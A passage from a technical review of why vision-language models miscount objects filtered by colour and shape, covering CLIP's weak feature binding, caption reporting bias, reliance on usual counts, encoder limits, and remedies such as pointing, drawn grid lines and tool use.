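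| Invented fault | Lines | Lines with a wrong feature | Marks that contradict the line | Lines marked | Total given | Misses | False inclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges two red circles | 19 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reads a red square as a circle | 20 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Swaps two colours | 20 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Accepts a red square | 20 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
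| Adds up wrongly | 20 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Each step of filtered counting now produces its own kind of error. Missing or repeated lines mean the model did not keep the shapes apart. Wrong colours or forms mean it misread a feature or attached it to the wrong shape, and if it swaps features between two shapes, both lines are wrong. If it marks a line that says "red square" when red squares don't fit the description, it failed to apply the description. If the total differs from the number of marked lines, the model miscounted them.

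Real models will mix these faults, so it is useful to measure how often each one occurs over many pictures. Picture A has 6 red squares and 9 blue circles, so 200 copies contain 1,200 red squares and 1,800 blue circles. If a model counted 10% of the red squares and 1% of the blue circles, it would be neglecting shape far more than colour, and false inclusions would raise its answer by an average of 0.69 per picture (6 × 0.10 + 9 × 0.01).

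Like any transcription, the listing shows only how the model behaves when it lists, and it may be more careful then than when it answers at once. The researcher should therefore collect the bare answers in separate conversations and compare the two. If a model lists and totals the red circles correctly but gives a wrong bare answer, it has the composition failure that Wang and colleagues describe, but the listing doesn't show which step went wrong in the bare answer. A text list of the 20 shapes, in random order, would help, because the model then only has to check each shape and keep a tally. If it also fails on the text, at least one of those two steps is faulty.

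Twenty clean shapes may be too easy for the strongest models, which rarely missed a red T among 32 letters. Doubling or quadrupling every number in the table of pictures would make the test harder and keep the proportions the same.

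## Why does training leave this skill weak?

Training and architecture could weaken filtered counting in four ways. An image encoder can learn to match pictures to captions without recording which colour goes with which shape. Captions seldom state how many objects a picture shows. A model may answer with the usual number of something instead of counting. The encoder may also discard detail that the language model needs. Experiments support the first three effects well, but none of those experiments tested filtered counting. Evidence for the fourth is mixed.

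### Matching captions without binding

CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with captions, supplied the image encoder for LLaVA-1.5 and set the pattern for many others. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and each produces a single vector. At every training step it receives a batch of N images with their N captions and computes the similarity S_jk between image j and caption k. The loss for image j is

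L_j = −log( exp(S_jj/τ) / Σ_k exp(S_jk/τ) ),

where the sum runs over all N captions and τ sets how strongly small differences in similarity count. The loss is low when an image lies much closer to its own caption than to the others in the batch. A second loss does the same for each caption. Researchers call this contrastive training.

If a picture's caption is "a red cube and a blue sphere" and the other captions in the batch describe weddings, dogs and cars, an encoder that registers only which words occur, not their order (a "bag of words"), will find the right caption. It fails only if the batch also contains "a blue cube and a red sphere", because the two captions then get the same score. The right one can have a probability of at most one half, so the loss for that image is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If one image in a thousand had its swapped caption in the batch (an invented rate),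 learning which colour goes with which shape would lower the average loss by only about 0.0007.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested whether models can use this shortcut on ordinary captions. They shuffled the words of the captions in two standard collections and asked models to match each picture to its caption. Most models lost little accuracy, and they also did well when the researchers cut the pictures into pieces and shuffled those instead. In a second test, the shortcut could not work because the two captions offered for each picture used the same words, with the adjectives swapped in one. For a picture of a crouched cat beside an open door, the wrong caption described an open cat and a crouched door. On 28,748 such pairs, CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

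Contrastive training does not always have this result. BLIP, whose training also includes a contrastive loss, scored 88% on the same pairs. Some of that score may come from language alone, since a model can reject a "crouched door" without using the image. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP further on batches that included swapped captions and similar-looking images, and its score rose to 71%. This supports their explanation, though CLIP still scored well below BLIP.

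With plain coloured solids, language gives no clue, because a blue cube is as plausible as a red one. In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022), CLIP had to pick the correct label for a picture from five options. It was right 92% of the time when the picture showed one object. With two objects, such as a red cube and a yellow sphere, it was right 31% of the time on the main set of test combinations. Two of the wrong labels swapped the objects' features ("red sphere", "yellow cube"), and the other two were random. A model that treats a label as a bag of words can usually rule out the random labels but has to guess among the other three, which gives 33%. CLIP's mistakes fit this account, with only the colour wrong in 53% of them, only the shape wrong in 45%, and both wrong in 1.5%.

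Pearson, Boulbarss and colleagues (2025) extended this test in *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*. They tested CLIP and also ViLT, which processes image patches and words together in one network, as vision-language models do. Before further training, CLIP scored 34% and ViLT 29% on the combinations held out from that training. After training on two-object pictures, ViLT reached 83% on the held-out combinations, while CLIP fell to 23%. A joint network therefore doesn't bind automatically, but it seems to learn binding more easily than two separate encoders. Part of the gap may arise because the researchers trained CLIP only on correct captions, with no swapped ones.

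### Does CLIP lack the information or fail to match it?

CLIP's image vectors can encode which colour belongs to which shape even when CLIP fails to match pictures to captions. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained linear probes to read the colour of a given shape from CLIP's vectors for two-object scenes. On colour-shape pairs absent from the probes' training data, the probes were right 96% of the time for image vectors and 100% for text vectors. Yet CLIP itself was only 58% accurate at choosing between the right caption and one with the colours swapped.

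The probe result somewhat overstates the binding. The researchers compare it with 12% for random choice among eight colours, but a probe that could detect only which two colours were present would be right half the time. An image encoder that they deliberately trained as a bag of words reached 66%. Probe accuracy on the image vector also fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many.

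Koishigarina and colleagues then multiplied the text vectors by one trained matrix and left both encoders unchanged. Accuracy on the two captions rose from 58% to 95%. The vectors therefore already contained the binding information, but the two encoders stored it in ways that did not line up. On photographs, accuracy on the attribute pairs from Yuksekgonul and colleagues rose only from 63% to 69%. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) attributes the weakness to the geometry of the space that images and captions share, which has far fewer dimensions than there are concepts to represent. The success of a single matrix suggests that this geometry is not the main obstacle for scenes with two simple objects.

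*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) explains how both results can hold. It reports that CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly the sum of one vector per object, so a probe can recover the objects. But the rule by which CLIP combines a colour and a shape into an object's vector is so complex that it does not carry over to new combinations. The paper also reports that encoders of the same type, trained from scratch on artificial scenes, recognised unseen combinations with high accuracy when the training data contained enough different combinations. Contrastive training can therefore teach a model to bind colour to shape if the training data are varied enough.

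It is less clear how much of this affects vision-language models. They do not use CLIP's text encoder, so a mismatch between CLIP's two encoders cannot cause their counting errors. Their own training also rewards binding more directly than CLIP's does. If an image shows a red cube and a sphere of another colour, a model continuing the caption "a red" has to rate "cube" above "sphere". It cannot do this from a bag of words, which does not record which object is red.

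The evidence that contrastive training causes binding errors is strong for CLIP's own caption matching, but weak for a vision-language model that miscounts red circles. CLIP's training could still leave too little information in the image tokens about which features belong to the same object. But in the comparison by Huang and colleagues, DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions, kept no more of this information overall than CLIP did.

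### What captions leave out

People who caption a photograph rarely count what is in it. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) attribute this to writers' tendency to say only as much as the reader needs. Few readers care whether a caption reads "six cats" or "a group of cats", and counting takes effort. Captions therefore systematically omit facts that anyone could check by looking at the picture, a pattern called reporting bias.

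Researchers searched collections of training data for number words and similar terms, then read 100 matches from each to see how many actually gave a count of something visible in the picture.

| Training data | Captions or texts with a counting term | Estimated share that truly state a count |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B (web captions) | 8.8% | 1.7% |
| COCO (captions by paid annotators) | 10.8% | 10.4% |
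| LLaVA-1.5 training data | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| Molmo training data | 28.8% | 16.8% |

The LAION estimate is rough. About 19 of its 100 matches must have been genuine, so the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 2.4%. Even 1.7% of two billion captions is about 34 million examples, so counts are rare only relative to the size of the dataset. The LLaVA figure shows a separate problem. GPT-4 wrote much of that data and got many of the counts wrong.

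Kamath and colleagues also tested whether scale makes up for the shortage. They scored 32 open versions of CLIP, of different sizes and with different amounts of training data, on 507 pictures of two to ten objects. Counting improved with scale, but so slowly that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computation. The two largest versions scored 59.0% and 60.0%, while a smaller one scored 64.1%. The pictures came from LAION, the dataset the models were trained on, so the scores may overstate how well the models count.

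The paper's title is too strong for counting, because scale did help with that, although it did nothing for words such as "left of" or "before". Generative models also did much better on the same pictures. Molmo 7B scored 83.8% and GPT-4o 90.9%, compared with 47.3% for LLaVA-1.5 7B. Counts appear nearly three times as often in Molmo's data as in LLaVA's, which fits the explanation, but the two models differ in many other ways.

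The effect was smaller in a controlled experiment. Kamath and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 13B further on one of two sets of 26,000 examples, with counting making up 6.9% of the first and 39% of the second. The model's score rose from 49.8% to 50.7% with the first set and to 54.4% with the second. The second set therefore led to about 19 more correct answers than the first on the 507 questions. More counting data probably helps, but this short round of extra training closed little of the gap to people.

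Kamath and colleagues set colour aside because they considered colour words common and easy to learn. "Black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION captions, and black shoes have roughly the same colour as a black horse. But to teach a model to count red circles, a caption would have to state the number of red circles in a picture that also contains other red things and other circles. None of the evidence above measures how common such captions are.

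If counts and the word "black" occurred independently, about 0.05% of LAION captions would contain both. Most of those would probably describe something like three black cats in a picture where every cat is black, so a model could learn to ignore the colour. Captions that count only some of the objects, such as the black cats among cats of several colours, are probably much rarer, but nobody seems to have counted them. Reporting bias is a well-documented cause of weak plain counting, and a plausible but unmeasured cause of weak filtering.

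### Answering with the usual number

A model can also answer from prior knowledge of the world instead of counting. To measure this, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures for *CounterCount*. One picture in each pair shows something familiar with its usual number of parts, such as a car with four wheels. In the other, an image generator changed only that number, for instance to six, and people checked the result. The model must choose how many of those parts the picture shows from four answers, which include the true number and the usual one.

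People were right on 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. The 16 models, with written reasoning switched off for the main test, averaged 91.6% and 49.5%. On the altered pictures, they gave the usual number 39.1% of the time and another wrong number 11.4% of the time. The usual number made up 77% of these errors, compared with the third expected from choosing among the wrong options at random. The pattern was the same when the models had to write the number without options.

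High accuracy on ordinary pictures does not show whether a model has counted anything. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the altered ones. Gemma 4 31B scored highest on the altered pictures, at 64.6%.

Accuracy on the altered images varied widely by category. Models gave the usual number for 73% of altered bugs and were right on only 20%. For houses and other buildings, they gave the usual number 9% of the time and were right on 82%. Accuracy was 29% for mythical creatures and 78% for both flags and food. For symbols, models scored only 66% on the ordinary versions and 54% on the altered ones, which suggests they have trouble seeing a symbol's parts even when it hasn't been altered.

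These figures reflect more than how firmly models expect a spider to have eight legs. Each category rests on 30 to 40 pairs, and the kinds of edits varied. Models gave the usual number 64% to 67% of the time when the edit removed parts, compared with 22% to 36% when it added them. Accuracy also fell from 69% when the true number was two to 20% when it was seven or more. For example, one edit takes a spider from eight legs to four, while another takes a cottage from one chimney to three. Bugs may therefore look worse partly because their numbers are larger or because more of their edits removed something.

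Further tests indicate that the expectation comes from recognising what is in the picture. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised average accuracy by 4.3 points, and so did a warning that some pictures might be altered. Written reasoning added 3.8 points in the four models tested with it. These gains are small compared with the gap of 42 points, so shallow recognition may start the error but not fully explain it.

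### Telling a usual answer from a binding error

A binding error takes its misplaced feature from another object in the picture, but a model can give the usual answer it has learned to expect even for a single object on an empty background. CounterCount has no distractors and no filter, since every leg on the spider counts, so the models it tested could not have wrongly included an object by swapping colours.

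Binding errors and reliance on a familiar number can produce the same wrong answer in a filtered count. Suppose a photograph of a chess game shows seven white pawns and eight black ones, and a model asked for the number of white pawns answers 8. It may have made a binding error, giving a black pawn the colour of a white knight, or it may have reported the number of pawns each side starts with. Two edits to the picture would help to distinguish these causes. If the answer is still 8 with the black pieces removed, binding cannot be the cause. If three white pawns are removed instead, leaving four, a model that relies on the usual number will still answer 8, while a single colour swap would give 5.

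Expectations about colour can mislead in the same way. A model that records a green banana among yellow ones as yellow may have copied a neighbour's colour, which is a binding error, or it may expect bananas to be yellow. Putting the green banana among purple plums would help tell these apart, because the model would still record yellow if it relied on expectation but purple if it made a binding error. Kamath and colleagues cite earlier work in which models handled such unusual colours well, so errors from expectation may be rarer than binding errors.

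Models' tendency to give the usual number can explain few of the failures described so far, because scattered shapes and thumb pins have no usual number. The models' answers for CountQA's red pins varied widely, which fits this, since a shared expectation would have made them cluster around one number. The explanation matters most for things that come in fixed sets, such as chess pieces, fingers or the wheels of a car. For those, CounterCount provides the clearest available evidence that a model can recognise a scene and still not count the objects in it.

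### Does the encoder discard the detail?

Tamarapalli and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that models might fail on CountQA because the encoder, or the layer that converts its output for the language model, discards fine detail. If they are right, a larger language model should not help much.

*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial test. In one of its 11 tasks, a model chooses how many objects match a given colour. The best of 32 models, LLaVA-OneVision 72B, was right 50.5% of the time and GPT-4o 29.1%, compared with 81.3% for people. GPT-4o scored 76.3% on questions about what colour something is or whether a colour is present, so naming colours was not the main difficulty. The test has no equivalent counting questions without the colour filter, so it cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from that filter.

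Liang and colleagues compared models' scores on this task with the sizes of their language parts and image encoders. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when the larger model always does better and 0 when size makes no difference. It was 0.76 for the language part and 0.36 for the image encoder, and the second figure was not statistically significant. They warn against concluding that the encoder is unimportant, because most of the models used encoders of 300 to 400 million parameters, and even a strong effect could go undetected with so little variation in size.

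Model families that share one type of encoder make a better comparison, because mainly the language part grows from one model to the next. The table below shows their scores on the filtered count.

| Family | Smallest version | Largest version |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 21.4% (0.5B) | 50.5% (72B) |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 25.2% and 34.0% (two 7B versions) | 35.9% (72B) |
| Cambrian | 29.1% (3B) | 32.0% (34B) |
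| Eagle-X5 | 35.0% (7B) | 35.9% (34B) |

The larger version of LLaVA-OneVision scored more than twice as high as the small one. Unless its training also improved the encoder, the encoder's output must have held information that the small version could not use. The other three model families gained little or nothing from the larger size, which could reflect either a limit in the encoder or weak training on counting. The percentages are consistent with a set of 103 questions, so differences of less than about ten points mean little.

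The 26B version of InternVL2.5 also uses a far larger encoder than the 8B version, with 6 billion parameters, yet the score rose only from 33.0% to 35.0%. Making these encoders larger does not seem to be enough by itself.

Poor colour vision probably doesn't cause the miscounting. *Vision Language Models Inherit Human Color Perception* measured the smallest colour differences that Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL 8B could detect, in more than 68,000 trials. These limits followed a formula modelled on human judgements of colour difference more closely than they followed any distance between raw pixel values. Red and blue are far apart on such a scale, so a model that confuses red pins with blue ones is probably mixing up which pin has which colour.

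CounterCount also gives evidence that some of the detail models miss does reach the visual tokens. In Qwen3-VL 8B, the token that produces the answer gave 35% more attention to the altered parts when the answer was right than when it was wrong. Alzahrani and colleagues then increased the attention to those parts in 14 open models, which adds no information to the visual tokens, and accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 3.3 points. This is a best case because they chose the most successful of 12 settings for each model. Most of the errors remained, and the experiment does not show whether the encoder had dropped the relevant detail in those cases.

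A narrower version of the same hypothesis is that models miscount because of low resolution, which probably matters most for small objects in crowded photographs. Cropping the pictures in MIMO-Bench raised average accuracy by about nine points, but it also removed many distractors, so enlargement alone probably added less than that.

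## What reduces the errors, and what does that reveal?

A remedy can test a proposed cause. If models miscount red circles because they process all the shapes at once and mix up their features, then making them process one shape at a time should help. Treisman and Gelade argue that people inspect objects this way, and several groups have tried to give models a similar procedure. But most of these remedies change more than one step of a filtered count, so a better score doesn't by itself show which step was failing.

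### Writing down one object at a time

Pointing means that a model writes the coordinates of objects before it answers. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained models to write a numbered pair of coordinates for each object, followed by its shape and colour. In one example, the question is whether the picture contains a blue H. The reply lists six blue Fs from the left of the picture, then a blue H, and ends with "True". For a counting question, the reply lists every object and then gives the total.

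The format splits the task into small pieces, because the model can draw on different visual tokens for each token it writes. When it writes an object's colour, it has just written the coordinates that specify where to look. This resembles the internal lookup by position that Assouel and colleagues found, except that the position is now in the text, where the model can read it exactly in later steps.

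For the example picture, this format would produce a list of all 20 shapes, and the model would still have to count the entries that contain both "red" and "circle". Molmo, an open model trained to point, writes coordinates only for the objects that match the question. It would have to filter out the red squares and blue circles inside the network before writing each point.

### Search heads in Molmo

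Molmo's training does not directly control where its attention goes, so the model could in principle write a list of coordinates without attending to each object in turn. To check this in Molmo 7B, Haputhanthri and colleagues recorded the model's attention to the picture while it wrote each pair of coordinates, then measured the distance between the centre of the strongest attention and the point the model wrote. The two points were closest in layer 19, where attention moved from object to object in step with the text.

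They then tested whether the attention determines which coordinates the model writes. They replaced the attention pattern at one step of the list with the pattern from another step and checked whether the model wrote the other object's position. The effect also peaked in layer 19, in a small group of attention heads they call search heads. Qwen2.5-VL 7B has similar heads. Preventing even a few of these heads from reading the image lowered accuracy substantially, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads made little difference.

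The same kind of swap shows how the model tracks which object it has reached. Suppose it goes through the objects in a picture in a fixed order, and the researchers interfere at the third and seventh.

- If the third step receives the attention pattern from the seventh, the model writes the seventh object's position and carries on with the eighth. It never returns to objects three to six.
- If the seventh step receives the pattern from the third, the model writes the third object again, but then continues with the seventh.
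- If the two patterns change places, the model skips ahead at the third step. When it later writes the third object, it resumes from the farthest object it had already reached.

Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that Molmo keeps a record of what it has counted. The behaviour would fit at least as well if Molmo kept a simpler record, of only the farthest point it had reached, because with a full checklist it would have gone back to the objects it skipped. Either way, an object that Molmo passes over early is likely to stay uncounted.

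### Training a model to point

Haputhanthri and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL 7B on the same pictures, one to give only the answer and the other to point before answering. Gemma 3 12B and LLaVA-1.5 7B gave similar results.

The search task is a conjunction search, which requires filtering by colour and shape together because some distractors share the target's colour and others share its shape. Each of the 2,000 training pictures held 50 letters, with at most one target. In testing, the targets were new combinations of colour and shape, and a picture could hold up to 50 of them. Both the pointing version and the direct version were nearly perfect with one target, but only the pointing version stayed accurate with more. Extra targets should make it easier to find one, so the direct version must have learned something other than a general search.

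The direct version may have learned to look for the odd one out. A picture with a single gray F among gray Ts and blue Fs has one object unlike all the others, and a picture with ten gray Fs has none. Even that shortcut requires the model to combine colour with shape, since neither feature alone makes the gray F unusual. The direct version's success with one target is therefore evidence that a model can learn to do some binding without writing anything down, while its failure with many targets points to a narrow strategy, not necessarily a failure to bind.

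For the counting task, the researchers trained on pictures of 6 to 10 objects and tested on 11 to 15. The pointing version generalised well, while the direct version fell to 0%. This result gives little evidence about binding, because the task had no filter and every object belonged in the total. The direct version had also never given an answer above 10 during this training, and its collapse resembles that of the small Go-board model.

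Pointing gets around that limit partly because the format numbers the objects. A reply about 12 objects contains the label "x12" just before the total, so the model can copy the number. But the labels don't explain the whole gain, because accuracy was lower when the researchers kept the labels and descriptions but replaced each coordinate with a dot. Coordinates also worked best immediately before each description rather than after it, as one would expect if the model uses them to find the object's features.

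Photographs were harder. The researchers trained both versions on 21,699 photographs with up to 10 objects and tested them on photographs with 11 to 15. The pointing version again generalised better, but both versions struggled even on photographs with 10 or fewer objects.

### Right points, wrong total

It is easier to see whether pointing improves the selection or the total when the model lists coordinates without numbering them. In *Getting to the Point*, Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to write such a list and then the total, and trained the same models to answer directly. The training pictures held one to nine identical shapes on a 9-by-9 grid, and the test pictures held 10 to 18. The table gives exact-match scores on the test pictures. For the last column, they ignored the model's stated total and counted the points it had written.

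| Model | Trained to answer directly | Trained to point, stated total | Trained to point, number of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 30.9% | 19.4% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 32.0% | 46.2% | 95.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 30.2% | 72.2% | 92.2% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 45.5% | 97.3% | 97.9% |

Pointing largely solved the problem of finding the objects for Qwen2.5-VL 3B, which wrote the right number of points four times out of five, but the model still usually gave the wrong total. InternVL3.5 got both the points and the total right.

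Two further tests show that the models get their total by counting the coordinates in their list, without checking the list against the picture. When Alghisi and colleagues replaced the picture with a black image and supplied the true coordinates, accuracy changed by at most about one point. When they removed one coordinate from the list, accuracy fell by 82 to 94 points. A red square that gets onto the list of red circles will therefore stay in the total.

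To test the effect of distractors, Alghisi and colleagues retrained the models on pictures with up to three distractors, then asked them to count blue stars in pictures with up to nine. Pointing stayed almost perfect in InternVL3.5 and Qwen2.5-VL 7B. In Qwen2.5-VL 3B and LLaVA-OneVision, the accuracy of pointing fell faster than that of direct answers as the number of distractors increased.

On a subset of these pictures, the researchers compared the points each model listed with the objects' true positions. All four models gave totals that matched their own lists at least 98.5% of the time. But the list itself was entirely correct in only 69.8% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL 3B and 70.6% for LLaVA-OneVision, compared with 95.8% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 99.1% for InternVL3.5. Without distractors, every model's list was correct at least 98% of the time on counts this small. So listing objects one at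 a time does not guarantee that a model picks the right ones.

The test is still less demanding than the red-circle picture. Its size (81 arrangements, nine counts, 23 kinds of distractor and three placements at each level of crowding) implies that all the distractors in a picture were alike. A model could then pick out the target stars by shape alone when the distractors were blue circles, or by colour alone when they were red stars.

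Pointing also helps only when a model has been trained to do it. When Alghisi and colleagues prompted five models to write coordinates first, without training them to, all five did worse on 10 to 18 objects than when they answered directly. InternVL3.5's accuracy fell from 46.8% to 24.4%, and that of Gemma 4 E4B, released in April 2026, fell from 22.5% to 16.6%. Molmo 7B had already been trained to point, and its accuracy on one to nine objects rose from 53.1% to 99.95% when it did so.

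### Lines across the picture

Izadi and colleagues changed the images but not the models. They drew three horizontal lines across each image to make four numbered rows, and told the model to scan the rows in order so that it would deal with a few objects at a time. The table gives scores without and with the lines. Search scores are harmonic means from 0 to 1, counting scores are exact matches, and a lower edit distance means a better description.

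| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, flat shapes | 0.48 to 0.73 | 0.34 to 0.66 | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Search, solids | 0.91 to 0.93 | 0.80 to 0.86 | 0.56 to 0.59 | 0.12 to 0.20 |
| Counting, flat shapes | 12.0% to 38.8% | 8.5% to 10.7% | 6.3% to 19.1% | 5.8% to 40.8% |
| Counting, solids | 15.0% to 31.0% | 17.3% to 22.0% | 14.0% to 36.4% | 8.5% to 26.7% |
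| Counting, photographs | 29.8% to 35.7% | 2.1% to 6.4% | 29.2% to 31.7% | 18.9% to 17.3% |
| Description, flat shapes | 1.94 to 1.62 | 3.01 to 2.20 | 3.65 to 4.39 | 8.12 to 7.39 |
| Description, solids | 7.91 to 7.98 | 9.45 to 8.39 | 9.78 to 10.84 | 11.76 to 10.84 |

The gains on search and counting are large for such a small change, but they are smaller on photographs. Description, the task that depends most directly on matching colours to shapes, improved least, and Llama 4 Scout got worse at it.

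Izadi and colleagues interpret the gains as evidence that the lines reduce binding errors, but their tests of other layouts with GPT-4o on flat shapes complicate that interpretation.

| Added to the picture | Search | Counting | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.48 | 16.9% | 1.81 |
| Numbered rows | 0.73 | 31.6% | 1.61 |
| Rows without numbers | 0.70 | 19.1% | 1.71 |
| Columns | 0.76 | 16.7% | 2.00 |
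| Grid | 0.72 | 17.4% | 2.43 |

All the layouts helped search about equally, but only the numbered rows helped counting much. If the lines worked by reducing one kind of interference, the layouts that helped search should also have helped counting. The row numbers probably let GPT-4o keep its place or write a subtotal for each row, which would reduce tally errors.

With the lines, Qwen2.5-VL counted correctly on 45%, 59% and 77% of pictures with 12, 16 and 20 objects, but on only 13% and 10% of those with 14 and 18. The three higher scores are all for multiples of four, and the picture had four rows. The model may often have reported the same number for every row, which can give the right total only when that total is divisible by four. This cannot fully explain the scores, because the model also scored 41% with 10 objects. GPT-4o's scores were not consistently higher for multiples of four.

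Drawing lines on the picture helped GPT-4o more than telling it to think step by step with the picture unchanged, on all four tasks that Izadi and colleagues tested. The ordinary search prompt already told the models to describe each shape and its colour before answering, so the lines improved on replies that already went through the shapes in text.

### Telling the model to count in parts

Guo and colleagues tried changing the prompt but not the picture. One new prompt told models to count the left half, then the right, and add the two. The other told them to count all the shapes of one type, then all those of the next. Averaged over the eight models, accuracy was 45% with the original prompt, 39% with the left-right prompt and 25% with the type-by-type prompt.

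The original and new prompts may not have been tested on the same pictures. The 45% comes from pictures with only one type of shape, and the same models averaged 38% over all three levels of the benchmark. Guo and colleagues do not specify which pictures they used for the new prompts. If they used all three levels, the left-right prompt made no difference. The type-by-type prompt did worse than the original whichever pictures they used, because the models averaged 31% with the original prompt even on three-type pictures.

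In all eight models, accuracy with the type-by-type prompt is within about three points of two thirds of the model's average over the three levels. The relative errors, between 38% and 50%, are also close to what would result if a third of the counts were zero or missing. For Qwen2.5 72B, losing a third of the counts this way would give an accuracy of 35% and a relative error of 37%, and the published figures are 35% and 38%. A fault in the replies or the scoring could therefore explain most of the drop, without the models counting any worse.

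The experiment is also a weak test of step-by-step counting. Guo and colleagues told the models to reply concisely in a fixed format with room only for the final numbers, so most of the models had nowhere to write the parts down. The pictures also contained nothing that needed filtering out.

More recent models can gain a lot from written steps. In *Give the Model a Finger*, thinking step by step raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 23% to 41% on photographs with 8 to 80 objects. The content of the steps seems to matter more than their number. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave 30 step-by-step replies about pictures with 80 or more dots. In six of them it tallied the dots row by row, and all six were exact. In the other 24 it added up estimates for each region, and only eight were exact.

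### Marking, cropping and other tools

The same study gave nine models tools that they could call up to six times per picture. A model could place numbered tags, enlarge a region, grey out objects it had counted, or lay a grid over the picture. None of the tools recognised objects, so the model still had to find them itself.

In one set of pictures, the models had to count by colour. Each picture had 6, 12, 20 or 30 red discs and as many blue ones, and the question asked for the number of red discs. Five of the models were tested on 16 of these pictures. The table shows how many they counted exactly when they answered directly, listed coordinates in text, placed tags and saw them drawn, or had all four tools.

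| Model | Direct answer | Coordinates in text | Tags | All tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-5 mini | 8 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Flash-Lite doubled its score with tags, while GPT-5 mini lost more than half of its correct answers. The other four models seem to have seen only four of these pictures each, which is too few to rank the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all four right with and without tools. Claude Sonnet 5 got three right when answering directly and three with tags, but two with all the tools.

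Pointing precision explains much of the difference between Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini. Across dot pictures and photographs combined, GPT-5 mini's tags typically landed about 4% of the picture's width from the object, and Flash-Lite's about 0.5%. In these 768-pixel-wide pictures, 4% is about 31 pixels, more than twice the radius of a disc. A tag that far off can easily land on a blue neighbour, so pointing would add selection errors absent from the direct answer.

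Seeing the tags made little difference to accuracy. Flash-Lite did as well on the red discs when it only wrote coordinates, and across all the tests, coordinates in text matched or beat drawn tags in 11 of 15 comparisons. Enlarging parts of the picture did not help much. In a separate test on 143 pictures without a colour filter, Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 25.2% to 28.0% with the crop tool alone, while Qwen3-VL-32B's fell from 32.2% to 25.2%. Cropping helped more in MIMO-Bench, where it also removed distractors.

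Adding a detector or segmenter would be a different kind of remedy, because the tool outlines the objects and so does the selecting for the model. LVLM-Count uses a detector, and Set-of-Mark prompting uses a segmenter. A better score with such a tool shows that the model can use a selection it is given, but not whether it could have made that selection itself. The tool can also pass on its errors. For example, a model that relied on boxes from GeCo, the specialised system that hardly filtered by kind, would overcount.

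Code has a similar limitation. A one-line program can count the red circles in a correct list of shapes, but the model still has to get that list from the picture. This is where Gemini's programs mostly failed on Liu's grid puzzles. In a clean drawing, a program could count patches of red pixels and check their outlines without the model recognising a single circle, so a high score obtained that way would not be evidence about binding.

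### Do models lack step-by-step attention?

Search in small open models gives the best support for the view that interference between objects causes binding errors and that taking objects in turn reduces it. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that after Qwen2.5-VL 7B learned to point, it attended much less to the half-matching distractors and more to the target. The advantage of writing coordinates before features also fits this view. But the direct version scored nearly perfectly with a single target, so training can also improve search without a written sequence.

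The counting gains are weaker evidence for that view. Numbered labels, numbered rows and written subtotals all make it easier to keep a tally, and none of the training experiments on counting required a model to match colours to shapes. Even with pointing, two of the four models that Alghisi and colleagues tested with distractors still made many selection errors.

Forcing a model to tag one object at a time did not help either. *Give the Model a Finger* tested two models on 68 dot pictures, allowing only one tag per call and showing the updated picture before the next. Accuracy was lower than when the models could place many tags at once, at 51.5% compared with 54.4% for Flash-Lite and 85.3% compared with 94.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Both models often stopped before they had tagged every dot. Gemini 3.7 Flash left 68% of the dots untagged and still usually gave the right total, so it must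 have counted most of them some other way.

Gemini 3.7 Flash may have counted the dots one by one in hidden reasoning. Before answering with a single number, it generated a median of about 480 reasoning tokens, and about 1,720 on pictures with 40 or more dots, which is enough to go through them all. But long reasoning is not always necessary. Claude Sonnet 5 generated no reasoning tokens for 90% of its direct answers and still counted 72% of the dot pictures exactly. Claude Opus 4.8 also managed without long reasoning in Wick's conjunction search, which, unlike the dot pictures, required combining colour with shape.
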